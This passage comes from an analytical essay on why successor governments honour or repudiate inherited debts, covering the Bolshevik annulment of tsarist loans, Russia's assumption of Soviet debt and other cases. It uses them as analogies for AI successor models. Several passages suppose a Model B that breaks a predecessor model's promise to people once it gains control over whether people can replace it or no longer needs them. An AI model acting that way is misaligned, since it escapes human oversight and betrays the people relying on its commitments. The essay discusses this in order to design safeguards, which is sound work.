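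Suppose two countries divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. The Declining country would win a war with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.3 next year. Each side loses 10 units in a war, and the winner takes everything from then on. If the Declining country fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units.

The Rising country wants to avoid a war, but the most it can offer this year is all 100 units. Next year it will be strong, and it will offer only enough to prevent a war. The Declining country could then expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 units from fighting, so it would get 20. Peace is therefore worth 100 + 20 = 120 units to the Declining country, and war is worth 130, so it attacks.

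Both countries lose by fighting. If the Rising country gave up 100 this year and 35 next year, the Declining country would have 135 and the Rising country 65. After a war they can expect 130 and 50. The Rising country would promise the 35, but once it is strong it will hand over only 20, and the Declining country knows this. Both sides know every number, so the war isn't caused by a lack of information.

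The size and speed of the shift matter most. If the Declining country's chance of winning fell only to 0.5 next year, it could expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units then. Peace would be worth 140, so it would not attack. A shift of the same total size is therefore less dangerous if it happens over many years, which leaves time to adjust the terms at each step.

In Mohseni's two-period model, people face the same choice as the Declining country, with a halt to AI development in place of war. Under the repayment condition, they should also judge a promise by the values of G and p that will hold when it falls due. If Model A depends on people for 8 units a year and Model B will depend on them for only 2, they should value the promise using G = 2 rather than 8. They could also ask for delivery before Model B takes over, while the value at risk is still 152.

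### Chains of short-lived players

The condition assumes that the successor cares about all future years, but governments can lose power. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of losing power each year and does not care what happens afterward. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With G = 8 and p = 1, the value at risk drops from 152 to about 25. On these numbers, most governments should refuse to pay any large inherited debt.

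Sanctions are one way around the problem. Bulow and Rogoff note that if creditors have legal rights against them, leaders can have a reason to repay even without an infinite future. A government about to fall still has a reason to settle with a creditor that can seize one of its ships this month.

Cooperation can also survive without sanctions if each player depends on the next. Suppose every government serves a single term, doesn't care about the other governments, and inherits a debt of 10. If it pays, lenders give it a new loan of 10, which its successor will have to repay. Money is short, so the loan is worth 15 to the government. If it refuses, it gets no loan. Paying therefore leaves it 5 units better off than refusing. The same is true of every later government, so repayment can continue indefinitely.

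If governments repay inherited debt only so that they can borrow again, none of them has a reason to repay once everyone knows which government will be the last. The last government has no successor to repay its loan, so nobody lends to it, and it has no reason to pay the debt it inherits. Lenders can foresee this and refuse to lend to the government before it, which then has no reason to pay either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier government, back to the first.

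An uncertain end does less damage than a known one. If each government has a 90% chance of being followed by another, lenders will advance about 9 against a promise of 10. The loan is worth 13.5 to the borrower, still more than the 10 it must pay. In this example, repayment continues as long as the chance of a successor is at least two in three.

Economists call such situations overlapping-generations games, and the standard example is support for the old. Workers feed retired people because the next generation will feed them only if they do. The next generation must not punish a worker for refusing to feed someone who had shirked, because that refusal enforces the rule. Everyone therefore needs to know why each earlier refusal happened, just as lenders need to know why a state defaulted to recognise a principled default.

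Bulow and Rogoff's objection also applies here. A worker who can store enough food for retirement without loss doesn't need the next generation, and so does better by keeping everything.

Models that a developer replaces every year would be in much the same position as the one-term governments. People could refuse to make deals with any model that had broken its predecessor's promise. Each model that wanted a deal of its own would then have a reason to keep the promise it inherited, even if it did not share its predecessor's goals and had no fears about how its own successor would treat it. The arrangement could fail once a model expected no successor, for example because it had gained control over whether people could replace it. If people could tell in advance which model that would be, they would stop making deals with the model before it, and the earlier models would also lose their reason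 to keep the promises they inherited.

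## Why the Soviet government repudiated tsarist debts and Russia later accepted Soviet ones

In 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' loans. After 1991 the Russian Federation took on nearly all of the Soviet Union's foreign debt, including shares that other republics had agreed to pay. Both governments had nearly empty treasuries and condemned the regimes they had replaced, so poverty and disapproval alone cannot explain why only the second accepted the debts it inherited.

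### The warning of 1905 and the promise of 1917

In December 1905, during an earlier revolution against Nicholas II, the St Petersburg soviet, a council of workers' delegates, published a Financial Manifesto together with a peasants' union and several socialist parties. Toussaint (2017) reproduces the text in *Russia*. The signatories told Russians to withdraw their savings in gold. They also resolved not to allow repayment of loans the government had taken out while "openly waging war against the entire people", because the people had never given the autocracy any authority. The police arrested the soviet's leaders the next day. Leon Trotsky, who presided over the soviet, later wrote that savings-bank withdrawals exceeded deposits by 90 million rubles that month, whereas deposits were normally slightly higher than withdrawals.

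Foreign lenders were not deterred, and a few months later the tsar's government sold a large new 5% loan, much of it in Paris. Under Alexander Sack's tests for odious debt, buyers of that loan would have had difficulty claiming they had not been warned.

Toussaint, who campaigns for debt cancellation, says the 1918 repudiation fulfilled the manifesto's pledge. Trotsky said the same in his autobiography. But the manifesto concerned loans made during a war on the people, and the Bolsheviks eventually annulled much more, including old railway loans and the debts of the Provisional Government, which had itself come to power through a revolution.

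The Provisional Government took over when the tsar abdicated in March 1917. It told other countries that it would honour the old regime's commitments, and it badly needed their money. *The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State* reports that in April its finance minister asked for an American loan of $500 million and said that worse terms than Britain and France received would humiliate Russia. The U.S. State Department's *Offer of a credit to the Russian Provisional Government* lists American credits totalling $325 million, opened between May and October. As the theory of self-interest predicts, the Provisional Government acknowledged the inherited debts while its creditors were supplying it with new loans.

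### What the decree annulled

The Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government in November 1917. Within weeks, one of their newspapers printed a draft decree, which the American consul general in Moscow sent to Washington (Simmers 1918, *The Consul General at Moscow (Simmers) to the Secretary of State*). The draft targeted foreigners by annulling loans raised abroad and domestic bonds held outside Russia.

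The final text, the Central Executive Committee's *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918), was broader. It annulled all state loans taken out by "the governments of the Russian landowners and bourgeoisie", including all foreign loans, and those governments' guarantees on loans to companies. Russians of small means could exchange up to 10,000 rubles of annulled bonds for a new Soviet loan, and the decree protected deposits in the state savings banks. Co-operatives and municipalities could apply for compensation. Short-term treasury notes stopped paying interest but stayed in circulation as money.

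The decree therefore sorted domestic creditors by class and treated every foreign creditor alike, whether a Paris bank or a retired schoolteacher in Lyon.

According to the Presidential Library's *The decree on abolition of the state loans*, the Bolsheviks abolished 60 billion rubles of debt, 16 billion of it foreign. The total is probably too high, because it seems to include treasury notes that the decree left in circulation. In a 1924 book cited by the decree's editors, the economists Leo Pasvolsky and Harold Moulton put the foreign debt at 13.8 billion rubles. They found that French lenders held 80% of the prewar government debt, while Britain held 70% of the war debt, so private savers held most of the French claims and the British treasury held most of Britain's.

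### Why the sources disagree about the date

Historians date the decree to anywhere from 14 January to 10 February 1918, mostly because Russia was changing calendars. It still used the Julian calendar, which ran 13 days behind the Western one. Lenin's government then abolished it, and 31 January was followed by 14 February, as Francis reported at the time.

| Event | Old calendar | New calendar |
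|---|---|---|
| The Council of People's Commissars adopts the decree | 1 January | 14 January |
| The Central Executive Committee approves it | 21 January | 3 February |
| *Pravda* publishes it | 26 January | 8 February |
| Date that Trotsky and some collections give | 28 January | 10 February |

The best date to use for the decree is 3 February, when the Central Executive Committee's approval completed it. The American ambassador reported that approval on 8 February (Francis, 1918), and 10 February is probably the date of another publication. The 13-day difference between the Julian and Gregorian calendars explains why the Presidential Library says the annulment took effect from 1 December, while a Reuters report in the Evening Post's *Russia's Repudiated Loans* (1918) gives 14 December.

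### The protest

Diplomats from nineteen Allied and neutral governments sent the Bolsheviks a joint note, according to the Evening Post. Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament on 18 March that the signatories regarded the decrees as "without force" and reserved the right to claim damages from the Russian government for their citizens' losses (Hansard, 1918). Balfour knew of no reply to the note.

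This was the usual continuity rule. France's finance minister defended it in 1919 by arguing that no country could borrow abroad if a change of government could cancel its debts. However, the creditor governments hoped that Russia would keep fighting Germany, which was more urgent to them than collecting the debts. In the spring of 1918 Lansing, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Russia (Francis)*, called any protest about the loans a "grave error" because it would not move the Soviet government and would help German propaganda.

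The article that accompanied the Bolsheviks' draft decree repudiating the debts called the moment "extremely well chosen", because the war had left the creditor countries too exhausted to fight another one over money.

### What bondholders expected

Russian bonds held most of their value in Paris after the decree, which suggests that many investors did not believe it. In *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, the economist Oosterlinck (2004) collected the daily Paris prices of a 50-year, 5% bond from the 1906 loan for all of 1918 and 1919. The price dropped from 56% of face value to 50.75% within a few days in mid-January 1918, when the first reports of a decree reached the market. On the day after *Pravda* published the final text, the bond traded at 55%. It never fell below 45% in the two years, averaged 56.1%, and stood at 62.5% in October 1919. By comparison, German bonds in London traded between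 0 and 20% during the Second World War.

Oosterlinck thinks the holders were hoping for one of several possible payers.

- A new Russian government might replace the Bolsheviks and honour the debt. Admiral Kolchak, who led the anti-Bolshevik forces in Siberia, promised to do so in November 1918.
- New states such as Poland might owe a share, as Bulgaria and Serbia had for the Ottoman debt in 1878. A short-lived Ukrainian government announced in September 1918 that it would pay interest on some of the bonds.
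- The French government might pay. It had encouraged its citizens to buy the bonds, and in the 1860s it had reimbursed about half of what they lost when Mexico repudiated the debts of Emperor Maximilian. It also paid the Russian coupons for January and February 1918.
- The Bolsheviks might change their minds.

In a later book on the subject, Oosterlinck adds a rescue by French banks.

To see which hopes mattered, he looked for days on which the return was unusually far from average and matched them to the news. Rumours of a counter-revolution on 30 April 1918 coincided with a rise of 8.7%, the largest of the period, and Kolchak's and General Denikin's victories in April 1919 coincided with a rise of 6.5%. Before the armistice, the bond also followed the fighting in France. It fell 7% on the day of a German attack in September 1918, perhaps because a defeated France could not have rescued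 anyone. Soviet offers to pay raised the price at first. It rose by about 9% in a week when Soviet representatives signalled in January 1919 that they might compromise, but slipped slightly when they offered to recognise the debts that February, as investors had noticed that no money followed.

The general pattern is convincing, but the links to single events are much less so. Oosterlinck could not explain nine of the 29 extreme days, and on another the bond fell 5% just as Kolchak captured a city. The rise after Ukraine's promise came as the last Allied offensive in France began. In some months hardly anyone traded the bond, so some prices may reflect very few sales. Oosterlinck also lists the Central Executive Committee's vote under 21 January, the Russian date, and so appears to measure the market's response 13 days too early.

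The price of 55% reflected the chance that anyone would pay, not just the Bolsheviks. If a Russian bond that everyone trusted would have sold for 80% of face value in wartime, investors who expected either full payment or none would have put that chance at about 69%. They could have been relying mostly on Kolchak or on French voters. Prices in a market for promises like Model A's would need to be interpreted with the same caution. If people expected the developer to compensate them when Model B broke a promise, they would pay a good price for it even if nobody trusted Model B.

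The expectation that foreign governments would compensate their bondholders might also have made it easier to refuse payment. Oosterlinck notes that the Bolsheviks had less reason to pay French savers if France was going to do so. Japan eventually bought back its citizens' bonds at no loss to them, and Italy gave its citizens about half the face value in Italian bonds. France did little more than let holders use some unpaid coupons to subscribe to a war loan.

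### Doctrine

The Bolsheviks gave moral reasons for repudiating the tsarist debts, and their supporters had held these views for years. Hassan Malik, a historian of the default, told Reuters that the Bolsheviks' position was that they would not have paid even if they could (*The Bolsheviks to Putin*, Cyprus Mail, 2022). Investors had not believed they would repudiate the debts, because they thought it would do Russia too much harm. FPRI's *Bankers and Bolsheviks* (2019), a review of Malik's book, says the Bolsheviks saw the loans as "odious debt". The idea fits, although Sack did not publish his treatise on odious debt until 1927.

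The Bolsheviks did not treat all foreign creditors alike. In March 1918, one month after annulling all foreign loans "without exception", they signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk with Germany, whose army had just advanced deep into their territory. In the settlement they recognised the Russian bonds that Germans held, and in August they agreed to send gold to pay them. Austria asked for the same terms but did not get them. During 1919 the Bolsheviks also offered several times to discuss or acknowledge the debts owed to the Western powers in exchange for peace. Oosterlinck doubts that they ever meant to pay, but their willingness to bargain over the debts strongly suggests that they did not regard repudiation as a matter of principle.

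Later Soviet practice was similar. *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts* (2023) finds that Moscow took inconsistent positions on inherited debts and showed little interest in justifying those positions legally. Doctrine probably explains why the Bolsheviks repudiated the debts openly and spared small Russian savers, but it does not explain which foreigners they paid.

### Inability to pay

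The Bolsheviks also could not have afforded the payments. Their newspaper put the cost of servicing the foreign loans at a billion rubles a year, or about 40 rubles per family. According to *Russian gold*, the tsar's government had already shipped £68 million of gold abroad during the war, worth 640 million rubles. That gold would have covered less than eight months of payments. Since 1914, France and Britain had been lending Russia the money it used to pay French and British bondholders.

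*Revolutionary Default*, a chapter of Malik's book, argues that the Provisional Government or any other successor would have had to default on a significant part of the debt even if the Bolsheviks had failed. This is persuasive, but it explains only the missed payments, not the repudiation. A bankrupt government can admit what it owes and ask for more time to pay. Several of the Bolsheviks' rivals did so, including Kolchak's government, which could not have paid a billion rubles a year either.

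Comparing the Bolsheviks with Kolchak's government is more informative than either side's stated principles. Both claimed to govern the same country and had inherited the same debts. Kolchak depended on the creditor governments for weapons and recognition, and he acknowledged what Russia owed. In October 1919, British and American lenders advanced his government $40 million, secured by gold in Hong Kong. The Bolsheviks were fighting an army that those governments supplied, and they had nothing to gain from a similar promise. Kolchak's officers may also have accepted the debts because they thought of themselves as the lawful heirs of the old Russia. But even their supporters in exile refused to accept the whole debt once the Allies had left Russia out of the peace talks at Versailles.

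Kolchak gave up nothing by making his promise, and he never had to keep it. A Model B that still relied on people might similarly acknowledge Model A's promise, but that would not show that Model B meant to keep it.

### War with the creditors and the value of future credit

The Soviet government issued the repudiation decree in February 1918, before British troops landed in the north that spring and before the larger landings of the summer. The creditor powers' invasion, which Toussaint and other sympathetic writers stress, therefore cannot have caused the repudiation. By the end of the year, more than 180,000 foreign troops were on Russian soil. The invasion made a settlement much harder and later gave the Soviet government a large claim of its own for damages.

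The Bolsheviks' view of the future probably mattered more at the start. In terms of the repayment condition, the yearly gain from creditors (G), the chance of losing it (p) and the weight on later years (d) were all low in early 1918. The creditors' money was going to the war, so there was little to borrow. A government that might not survive the year had little reason to care about its credit in 1925. Some of its leaders also expected revolutions in Germany and Austria, and if the capitalist lenders were about to disappear, their goodwill didn't matter. But the cost of paying (D) was immediate and enormous.

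Any one of these would have made repudiation tempting, and they all occurred at once, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. The decree's drafters even predicted that annulling the loans would improve Russia's credit. The American consul general suspected that this was only for show, but a government that has shed its old debts does have more income to repay new lenders. *It's time we reconsidered the principle that states must always repay* (Lienau, 2014) reports from correspondence between banks and governments that some newer American banks did want to lend to the Soviets, partly to get ahead of established European rivals.

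### What the refusal cost

G rose when the civil war ended, because the Soviet government needed foreign credit to rebuild. The Presidential Library gives this need as the reason the government began to talk about the debts again.

The main European powers met Soviet delegates at Genoa in April and May 1922. The Western governments wanted recognition of the old debts and compensation for property that the Bolsheviks had nationalised. The Soviet delegates were willing to acknowledge prewar debts if they received large new credits and the Allies wrote off the war debts. They also claimed damages for the intervention. The two sides could not agree. During the conference, Germany and Soviet Russia signed a separate treaty at nearby Rapallo in which each gave up its claims against the other.

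This broke the creditors' common front. *Reasserting debt repudiation ends with success* (Toussaint, 2017) describes what followed as a victory for Moscow. Each government feared that others would take the Russian market, and companies at home pressed for a deal. Britain had already promised in a 1921 trade agreement not to seize Russian gold or goods arriving there, giving up one of the sanctions in Bulow and Rogoff's theory. Britain, France and Italy recognised the Soviet government by the end of 1924. German banks agreed a credit in 1926, the Midland Bank in London lent £10 million in 1927, and loans from Vienna and Norway followed. Sack, a bitter opponent of the Soviet regime, wrote in the late 1930s that it could get commercial credit practically just by asking.

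These facts weaken the idea that repudiation leads to permanent exclusion, but Toussaint concludes too much from them. For example, he cites a British promise in 1924 to guarantee a Soviet loan, but that promise depended on a prior settlement with British bondholders, and Parliament never ratified the treaty. He also mentions that the United States founded an export bank in 1934 to finance Soviet trade. The bank made no such loans in those years because talks on the old debts broke down. Most of the credit the Soviets did receive was for buying the lender's own exports. The tsars had sold fifty-year bonds to the French public, but the Soviet Union did not return significantly to the international bond market until the late 1980s.

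The penalty for repudiation was lasting but partial. It also hurt the Soviet government less than it would have hurt one that planned to rely on private foreign capital, because the Soviets had chosen, from the nationalisations of War Communism onwards, to develop without much of it.

### The settlements of 1986 and the 1990s

The Soviet Union settled with Britain on 15 July 1986, and Toussaint puts the compensation at 1.6% of the bonds' updated value. The money came from Russian balances frozen in London since the revolution, so Moscow paid nothing new. France obtained $400 million from Boris Yeltsin's government, about 1% of French claims. Oosterlinck dates that settlement to 1993, but Toussaint's date of 1997 is better supported because it is based on the French Senate's record of the final agreement and Russia paid between 1997 and 2000.

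Toussaint concludes that a country can repudiate its debts "without major consequences", but his percentages depend on how one updates a claim almost seventy years old. At 5% compound interest, a debt of 100 in 1918 grows to about 2,760 by 1986, and 1.6% of that is 44. The same payment is 1.6% of what the creditor is owed with interest, or 44% of what the creditor lent, although inflation would have destroyed most of its value. By either measure, the bondholders did very badly, and few of those who bought in 1906 lived to see the settlement.

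Some investors still hoped for repayment decades after the Soviet government repudiated tsarist debts. In 1954, when France and the Soviet Union signed an agreement, the price of one tsarist bond in Paris rose sixtyfold from almost nothing.

### Why Russia accepted the Soviet debts

By the autumn of 1991, the Soviet Union was falling apart and could not pay its creditors. The main Western governments wanted to know who would owe them the money. In October they persuaded most of the remaining republics to accept joint and several liability, under which a creditor may demand the whole debt from any one debtor. In December the republics divided the debt and the Soviet Union's foreign assets among themselves. Russia's share was about 61% and Ukraine's about 16%.

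The division did not work. Under joint liability, each republic was answerable for all the others, and few had any foreign currency. Only Russia was paying a substantial amount. From 1992 it therefore offered to take over each republic's share of the debt if the republic gave up its share of the assets, an arrangement that became known as the zero option. Most accepted. Ukraine signed an agreement in 1994 but never ratified it, and continued to claim part of the property. The three Baltic states had refused any share from the beginning, arguing that the Soviet Union had annexed them illegally. In April 1993 Russia formally accepted responsibility for the debt to foreign creditors, and Western governments agreed to postpone a large part of the payments.

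The assets included embassies, gold, bank accounts and loans to developing countries. On paper those loans were worth more than the Soviet Union owed, though Russia could never have collected most of them. The status of being the Soviet Union's continuation was worth at least as much. In December 1991 Yeltsin told the United Nations that Russia was continuing the Soviet membership, including the permanent Security Council seat and its veto. The other members of the new Commonwealth of Independent States supported him, and nobody objected. In January 1992 Russia told foreign governments that it would continue to carry out Soviet treaties.

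Russia's claim to continue the Soviet Union suited almost everyone, unlike Serbia and Montenegro's claim to continue Yugoslavia. Western governments wanted one debtor and one government in control of the nuclear weapons, and the smaller republics wanted to be rid of the debt. Russia took the Soviet seat on the Security Council by claiming to be the same state, so it could hardly have disowned the Soviet debt.

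Yeltsin's government also needed its creditors, like Kolchak's and unlike Lenin's. It was trying to build a market economy with Western loans, and it could expect those loans only if it dealt with the old ones. It did not argue that the Soviet debts were odious, although it had plenty of grounds to do so, since nobody had elected the Soviet leaders who borrowed the money.

A developer could copy this bargain. Suppose Model A leaves behind computing time and permissions worth 120 units in total, and Model B inherits them only if it accepts Model A's promise to leave people 100 units. Model B then has a reason to call itself Model A's continuation. But if it can take all 120 units on the first day, it has no further reason to keep the promise, so people would have to release the benefits gradually. The Security Council seat worked in much the same way, because its value depended on other states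 continuing to deal with Russia as the holder.

Russia accepted the Soviet debts but gave them lower priority than its own international bonds. When it ran out of money in 1998, it stopped paying much of the Soviet-era debt but kept paying the international bonds it had issued since independence. In 2000 the banks that held Soviet-era loans gave up more than a third of what they were owed in exchange for new bonds on which the Russian Federation itself was the debtor. The banks counted the change of debtor as part of their compensation because they had learned that Russia was more likely to pay debts it had taken on itself than debts it had inherited.

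## What separated regimes that paid from regimes that refused

Lenin's and Yeltsin's governments differed in their need for credit, their aims and the pressure they faced, so Russia's history alone can't show which difference mattered most. The table below adds eight successors. Its last three columns are judgements, and it is easy to conclude that a government strongly needed credit when you already know it paid.

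| Successor | What it inherited | What it did | Reason it gave | Need for credit or recognition | Creditors' means of pressure | Break with predecessor's aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1790 | About $54 million of federal debt, and $25 million from the states | Paid foreigners in full, gave domestic creditors less interest | Honour, and credit for future wars | High | Refusing new loans | Small |
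| France, after 1815 | Napoleon's unpaid bills and foreigners' claims against his government | Paid, after bargaining some claims down | Restoring France's credit | High | An occupying army of 150,000 | Large |
| China, 1912 | The rest of a 450-million-tael indemnity, plus war and railway loans | Accepted all debts from before the revolution | Good standing among nations | High | Control of customs revenue, troops, recognition | Moderate |
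| China, 1949 | Bonds of the empire and the republic, already in default | Repudiated them, settled with British holders in 1987 | Debts of defunct governments did not bind it | Low in the West, because Moscow was lending | Weak | Very large |
| West Germany, 1953 | About 30 billion marks of prewar debt and postwar aid | Accepted liability, and creditors halved the total | Responsibility for the old Reich's debts | High | Occupation and limits on self-government | Large |
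| South Africa, after 1994 | Government debt worth about half a year's national output | Paid | Protecting credit and investment | High | Withholding new money | Large, but negotiated |
| Ecuador, 2008 | $3.2 billion of foreign bonds | Stopped paying, then bought most of them back at 35 cents on the dollar | An audit found the bonds illegitimate | Low for a time | Lawsuits, exclusion from the bond market | Moderate |
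| Syria, since December 2024 | Disputed billions claimed by Iran and Russia, and $15.5 million of arrears to the World Bank | Let donors clear the arrears, negotiated with Russia, resisted Iran | Damage that Assad's allies had done | High, though not from Iran | Differed by creditor | Very large |

### What the governments that paid needed

The first five governments to accept most of their debts (those of the United States, France, republican China, West Germany and South Africa) all urgently needed something from outsiders.

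Under the Articles of Confederation, the United States fell behind on its debts to France and Spain and kept paying Dutch investors only by borrowing more from them. In January 1790 Alexander Hamilton told Congress that the debt was the price of liberty and that the country would have to borrow again in an emergency, especially a war. The Funding Act of that August promised foreign creditors full payment. Domestic creditors received new bonds, but a third of the principal paid no interest until 1801, which cut their return from 6% to about 4% until then. Both groups had financed the same war, so fairness doesn't explain the difference well. Dutch bankers could refuse the next loan, while an American holding old certificates was unlikely to get a better offer.

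Congress also had to decide who should receive the money. Many soldiers and suppliers had sold their certificates to speculators for a fraction of face value. In the same month that he answered Jefferson's letter on the rights of the living, James Madison proposed dividing the payment between the original owners and the buyers. The House rejected this 36 to 13. Hamilton had argued that nobody would pay a good price for government bonds if the government could later decide that the buyer did not deserve them.

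China's republicans needed recognition as much as money. In January 1912, while the emperor was still on the throne, Sun Yat-sen's provisional government announced that it would honour every treaty, loan and indemnity the imperial government had agreed to before the revolution began in October 1911, and reject any agreed to after that. This reassured existing creditors and warned banks not to finance the emperor's side. Kremer and Jayachandran later proposed advance declarations with similar aims. In 1913 the republic borrowed £25 million from banks of five foreign powers, which took the salt tax as security and had foreigners help supervise its collection. A large part of the loan repaid old debts.

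South Africa needed foreign credit because international banks had stopped renewing its loans in 1985. In late 1993, before the first democratic election, a transitional council that included the African National Congress backed an $850 million loan from the International Monetary Fund. But foreigners held only a small part of the government's own debt. South African pension funds, including the one for civil servants, held much of the rest. Repudiating those bonds would have hurt people whose cooperation the new government needed, and the government might have had to cover the pension losses itself. Refusing to pay would therefore have saved much less than the size of the debt suggests.

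### The same debts under different successors

It is easier to see what a successor's circumstances contribute when two successors face similar debts.

In 1949 China's Communists refused to pay some of the bonds that the republic had accepted in 1912, including those the imperial government had sold in 1911 for the Huguang railways. The bonds were no more odious than they had been in 1912, but creditors had lost most of their means of pressure. Foreigners no longer ran China's customs service, and the war with Japan had stopped most payments a decade earlier. China also had another lender in the Soviet Union, which lent the new government $300 million in 1950.

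China's new government was selective about what it inherited. Its provisional constitution of September 1949 said it would examine the old government's treaties one by one and decide which to recognise, revise or cancel. In 1971 it took over China's seat at the United Nations, with the veto on the Security Council. But it still denied the debts, telling the United States in 1983 that it recognised none of the foreign debts of "defunct" Chinese governments. Russia took over the Soviet seat, which also had a veto, in 1991 and accepted the Soviet debts. China's example suggests that taking the seat did not force Russia to accept them, and that Russia's need for Western loans probably mattered more than any wish to be consistent.

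Two German states replaced Hitler's Reich, and only one accepted its debts. In March 1951 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer confirmed in writing that West Germany was liable for the Reich's prewar foreign debts. The occupying powers had made this a condition for giving his government more control over its own affairs. At a conference in London, creditors reduced about 30 billion marks of debt to about 14.5 billion and spread the payments over many years. They postponed some of the interest until Germany reunited, and Germany finished paying it in October 2010. East Germany called itself a new state and accepted none of the prewar debt. It depended on Moscow, which had no reason to help Western bondholders.

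Most of West Germany's prewar debt dated from the democratic Weimar Republic, so accepting it did not mean paying for Hitler's rule. The London agreement postponed claims arising from the Second World War. West Germany is therefore a weaker example of a successor government taking on a tyrant's debts than it first appears.

France after 1815 and Spain after 1823 make another pair. Foreign armies restored a Bourbon king in both countries. Louis XVIII faced creditors whose governments had troops on French soil. The allies had also imposed an indemnity of 700 million francs and linked an early end to the occupation to payment. In 1817 the French government began raising the money through the British and Dutch banking houses Baring and Hope. In 1818 it settled the claims of foreign subjects for about 240 million francs, and the troops left that autumn.

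Ferdinand VII of Spain, by contrast, cancelled the foreign loans that a liberal government had raised between 1820 and 1823. The French army that restored him had come to overthrow that government, so France, the power with most influence over him, had no wish to see the liberals' lenders paid. Bankers in Paris were also willing to lend to him despite the cancellation. Foreign armies thus affected the two kings very differently, depending on whether the government that sent the army wanted the debts paid.

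### How much the new rulers' aims mattered

The table gives only modest support to the idea that a regime will reject its predecessor's promises if it rejects what the predecessor stood for. West Germany and democratic South Africa broke sharply with the regimes before them but accepted most of their debts. Ecuador's government of 2008 was elected under the same state and currency as its predecessors, but it refused to pay.

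But need and aims should not be treated as rival explanations, because a regime's aims can affect whether it needs its creditors. Mao Zedong announced in June 1949, before he had won the civil war, that China would side with the Soviet Union. His government therefore chose to do without much Western credit, as the Soviet government had before it. In the repayment condition, new aims reduced G, the yearly gain from dealing with the creditors.

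Similarly, if Model B had very different goals from Model A but still wanted computing time that only people could supply, it might leave the promised 100 units alone. But with different goals, it might also want nothing that people could offer. So people would need to ask what Model B wants from them, as well as how closely its goals match Model A's.

### Ecuador's audit

Rafael Correa became president of Ecuador in January 2007 and appointed a commission to audit the country's debts. In November 2008 the commission reported serious illegalities in Ecuador's foreign borrowing. Correa called the debt immoral and illegitimate, and in December he stopped paying two sets of bonds, due in 2012 and 2030. Ecuador could have afforded the interest due, which was about $31 million, because it had more than $5 billion in reserves.

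Under the test described earlier, a government shows it is acting on principle when it refuses only the tainted part of its debt. Ecuador refused only part of its debt, but its choice of which part did not follow its own audit very closely. It refused $3.2 billion out of a public foreign debt of roughly $10 billion and kept paying a third bond and its loans from development banks, which spared lenders that could still be useful to it. The audit commission had also criticised many of those other loans.

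In 2009 Ecuador bought back about 91% of the two sets of bonds at 35 cents on the dollar, retiring some $2.9 billion for about $1 billion. This looks more like the bargaining Bulow and Rogoff describe than like repudiation, since the holders got something and Ecuador avoided years of lawsuits. It then borrowed from China, partly by promising future deliveries of oil. In 2014 it sold $2 billion of new bonds at 7.95% interest, so the refusal had not shut it out of credit permanently, though borrowing was still expensive.

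### Syria's debts to Iran, Russia and the World Bank

Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. This changed Syria's government but did not create a new state, so Assad's debts remain Syria's under the continuity rule. Their size is unclear. Estimates of Iran's claim from Iranian politicians and leaked documents range from $20 billion to $50 billion, while in early 2025 the new finance minister put Syria's total foreign debt at $20 billion to $23 billion.

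During its first year, the new government treated three creditors in three ways.

- Iran's foreign ministry said in December 2024 that Syria's obligations would pass to the new government. Syrian press reports that month said the new authorities were instead preparing to claim $300 billion from Iran for the damage it had done in the war.
- The new authorities reportedly asked Russia in January 2025 to cancel its loans to Assad, and they ended a Russian company's lease on the port of Tartus. But in October Sharaa told Vladimir Putin in Moscow that Syria would respect its past agreements with Russia.
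- The World Bank could not make new grants until Syria cleared about $15.5 million of arrears. Saudi Arabia and Qatar paid them in May 2025, and in June the bank approved a $146 million grant to repair the electricity grid.

Iran and Russia had both lent to Assad while helping him fight the people who now govern Syria. Under Alexander Sack's tests for odious debt, their claims should face much the same objections. But Russia could still do more for the new government. It had military bases on the coast, a veto at the United Nations, and oil and banknotes that Syria needed. Iran had lost its forces in the country and had little that the new leaders wanted. The contrast fits the self-interest view well because both cases involve the same predecessor and successor.

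Syria's record so far is still weak evidence of how it will behave when it has to pay. Sharaa's assurance in Moscow cost him nothing at the time, like Kolchak's promise to honour the tsars' debts, and other governments paid the World Bank arrears. People could likewise make it easy for Model B to keep a promise by having someone else provide what the promise requires, but they would learn little about whether Model B would keep one when it had to give something up itself.

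### How rare full repudiation is

A few well-known cases can give a distorted idea of how often successors refuse to pay anything. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) measures what foreign banks and bondholders lost in 327 debt restructurings from 205 periods of default between 1815 and 2023. In a restructuring, creditors exchange their old claims for new ones on worse terms. The "haircut" is the share of present value they lose, so a creditor who exchanges a claim worth 100 for one worth 60 takes a 40% haircut.

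The average restructuring cost creditors 42%, and half cost them less than 38%. In just over half, the government delayed payment but did not reduce the principal. More than a third of the defaults took two or more restructurings to resolve, so the study also combines the losses from each default. For example, a creditor who loses 30% and then 40% of the remainder has lost 58% in total. By this measure, the average loss was 46%, and it has hardly changed in two centuries.

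Only ten of the 327 cases, or 3%, ended in a total loss. They fall into a few groups.

- Restored rulers cancelled the loans of opponents they had just defeated. This happened in Spain after 1823, in Portugal in 1834 and in Mexico after the fall of Emperor Maximilian.
- Communist revolutionaries repudiated foreign debts in Russia, China and Cuba.
- The Soviet Union annexed Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and nobody ever paid their foreign debts.
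- The Ottoman Empire broke up after the First World War, and its remaining creditors in this case got nothing.
- The parliament of the Dominican Republic declared a loan illegitimate in 1872.

The restorations fit an old exception to continuity. Howse (2007), in *The Concept of Odious Debt in Public International Law*, notes that Hugo Grotius would not have held a state to a usurper's contracts once his opponents had removed him. William Howard Taft rejected that idea in the Costa Rica case in 1923. Still, a government that has just won a civil war has an obvious reason not to repay a loan that paid for the other side's army, and it will want to discourage future lenders from funding its rivals.

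Successors sometimes paid some creditors even in cases described as a "total loss". Graf von Luckner and colleagues count later settlements with British and French holders covering about $1.6 billion (6.5%) of Russia's repudiated debt, which was worth $23.9 billion in 2020 prices. For China, settlements covered $154 million (4%) of $4.1 billion.

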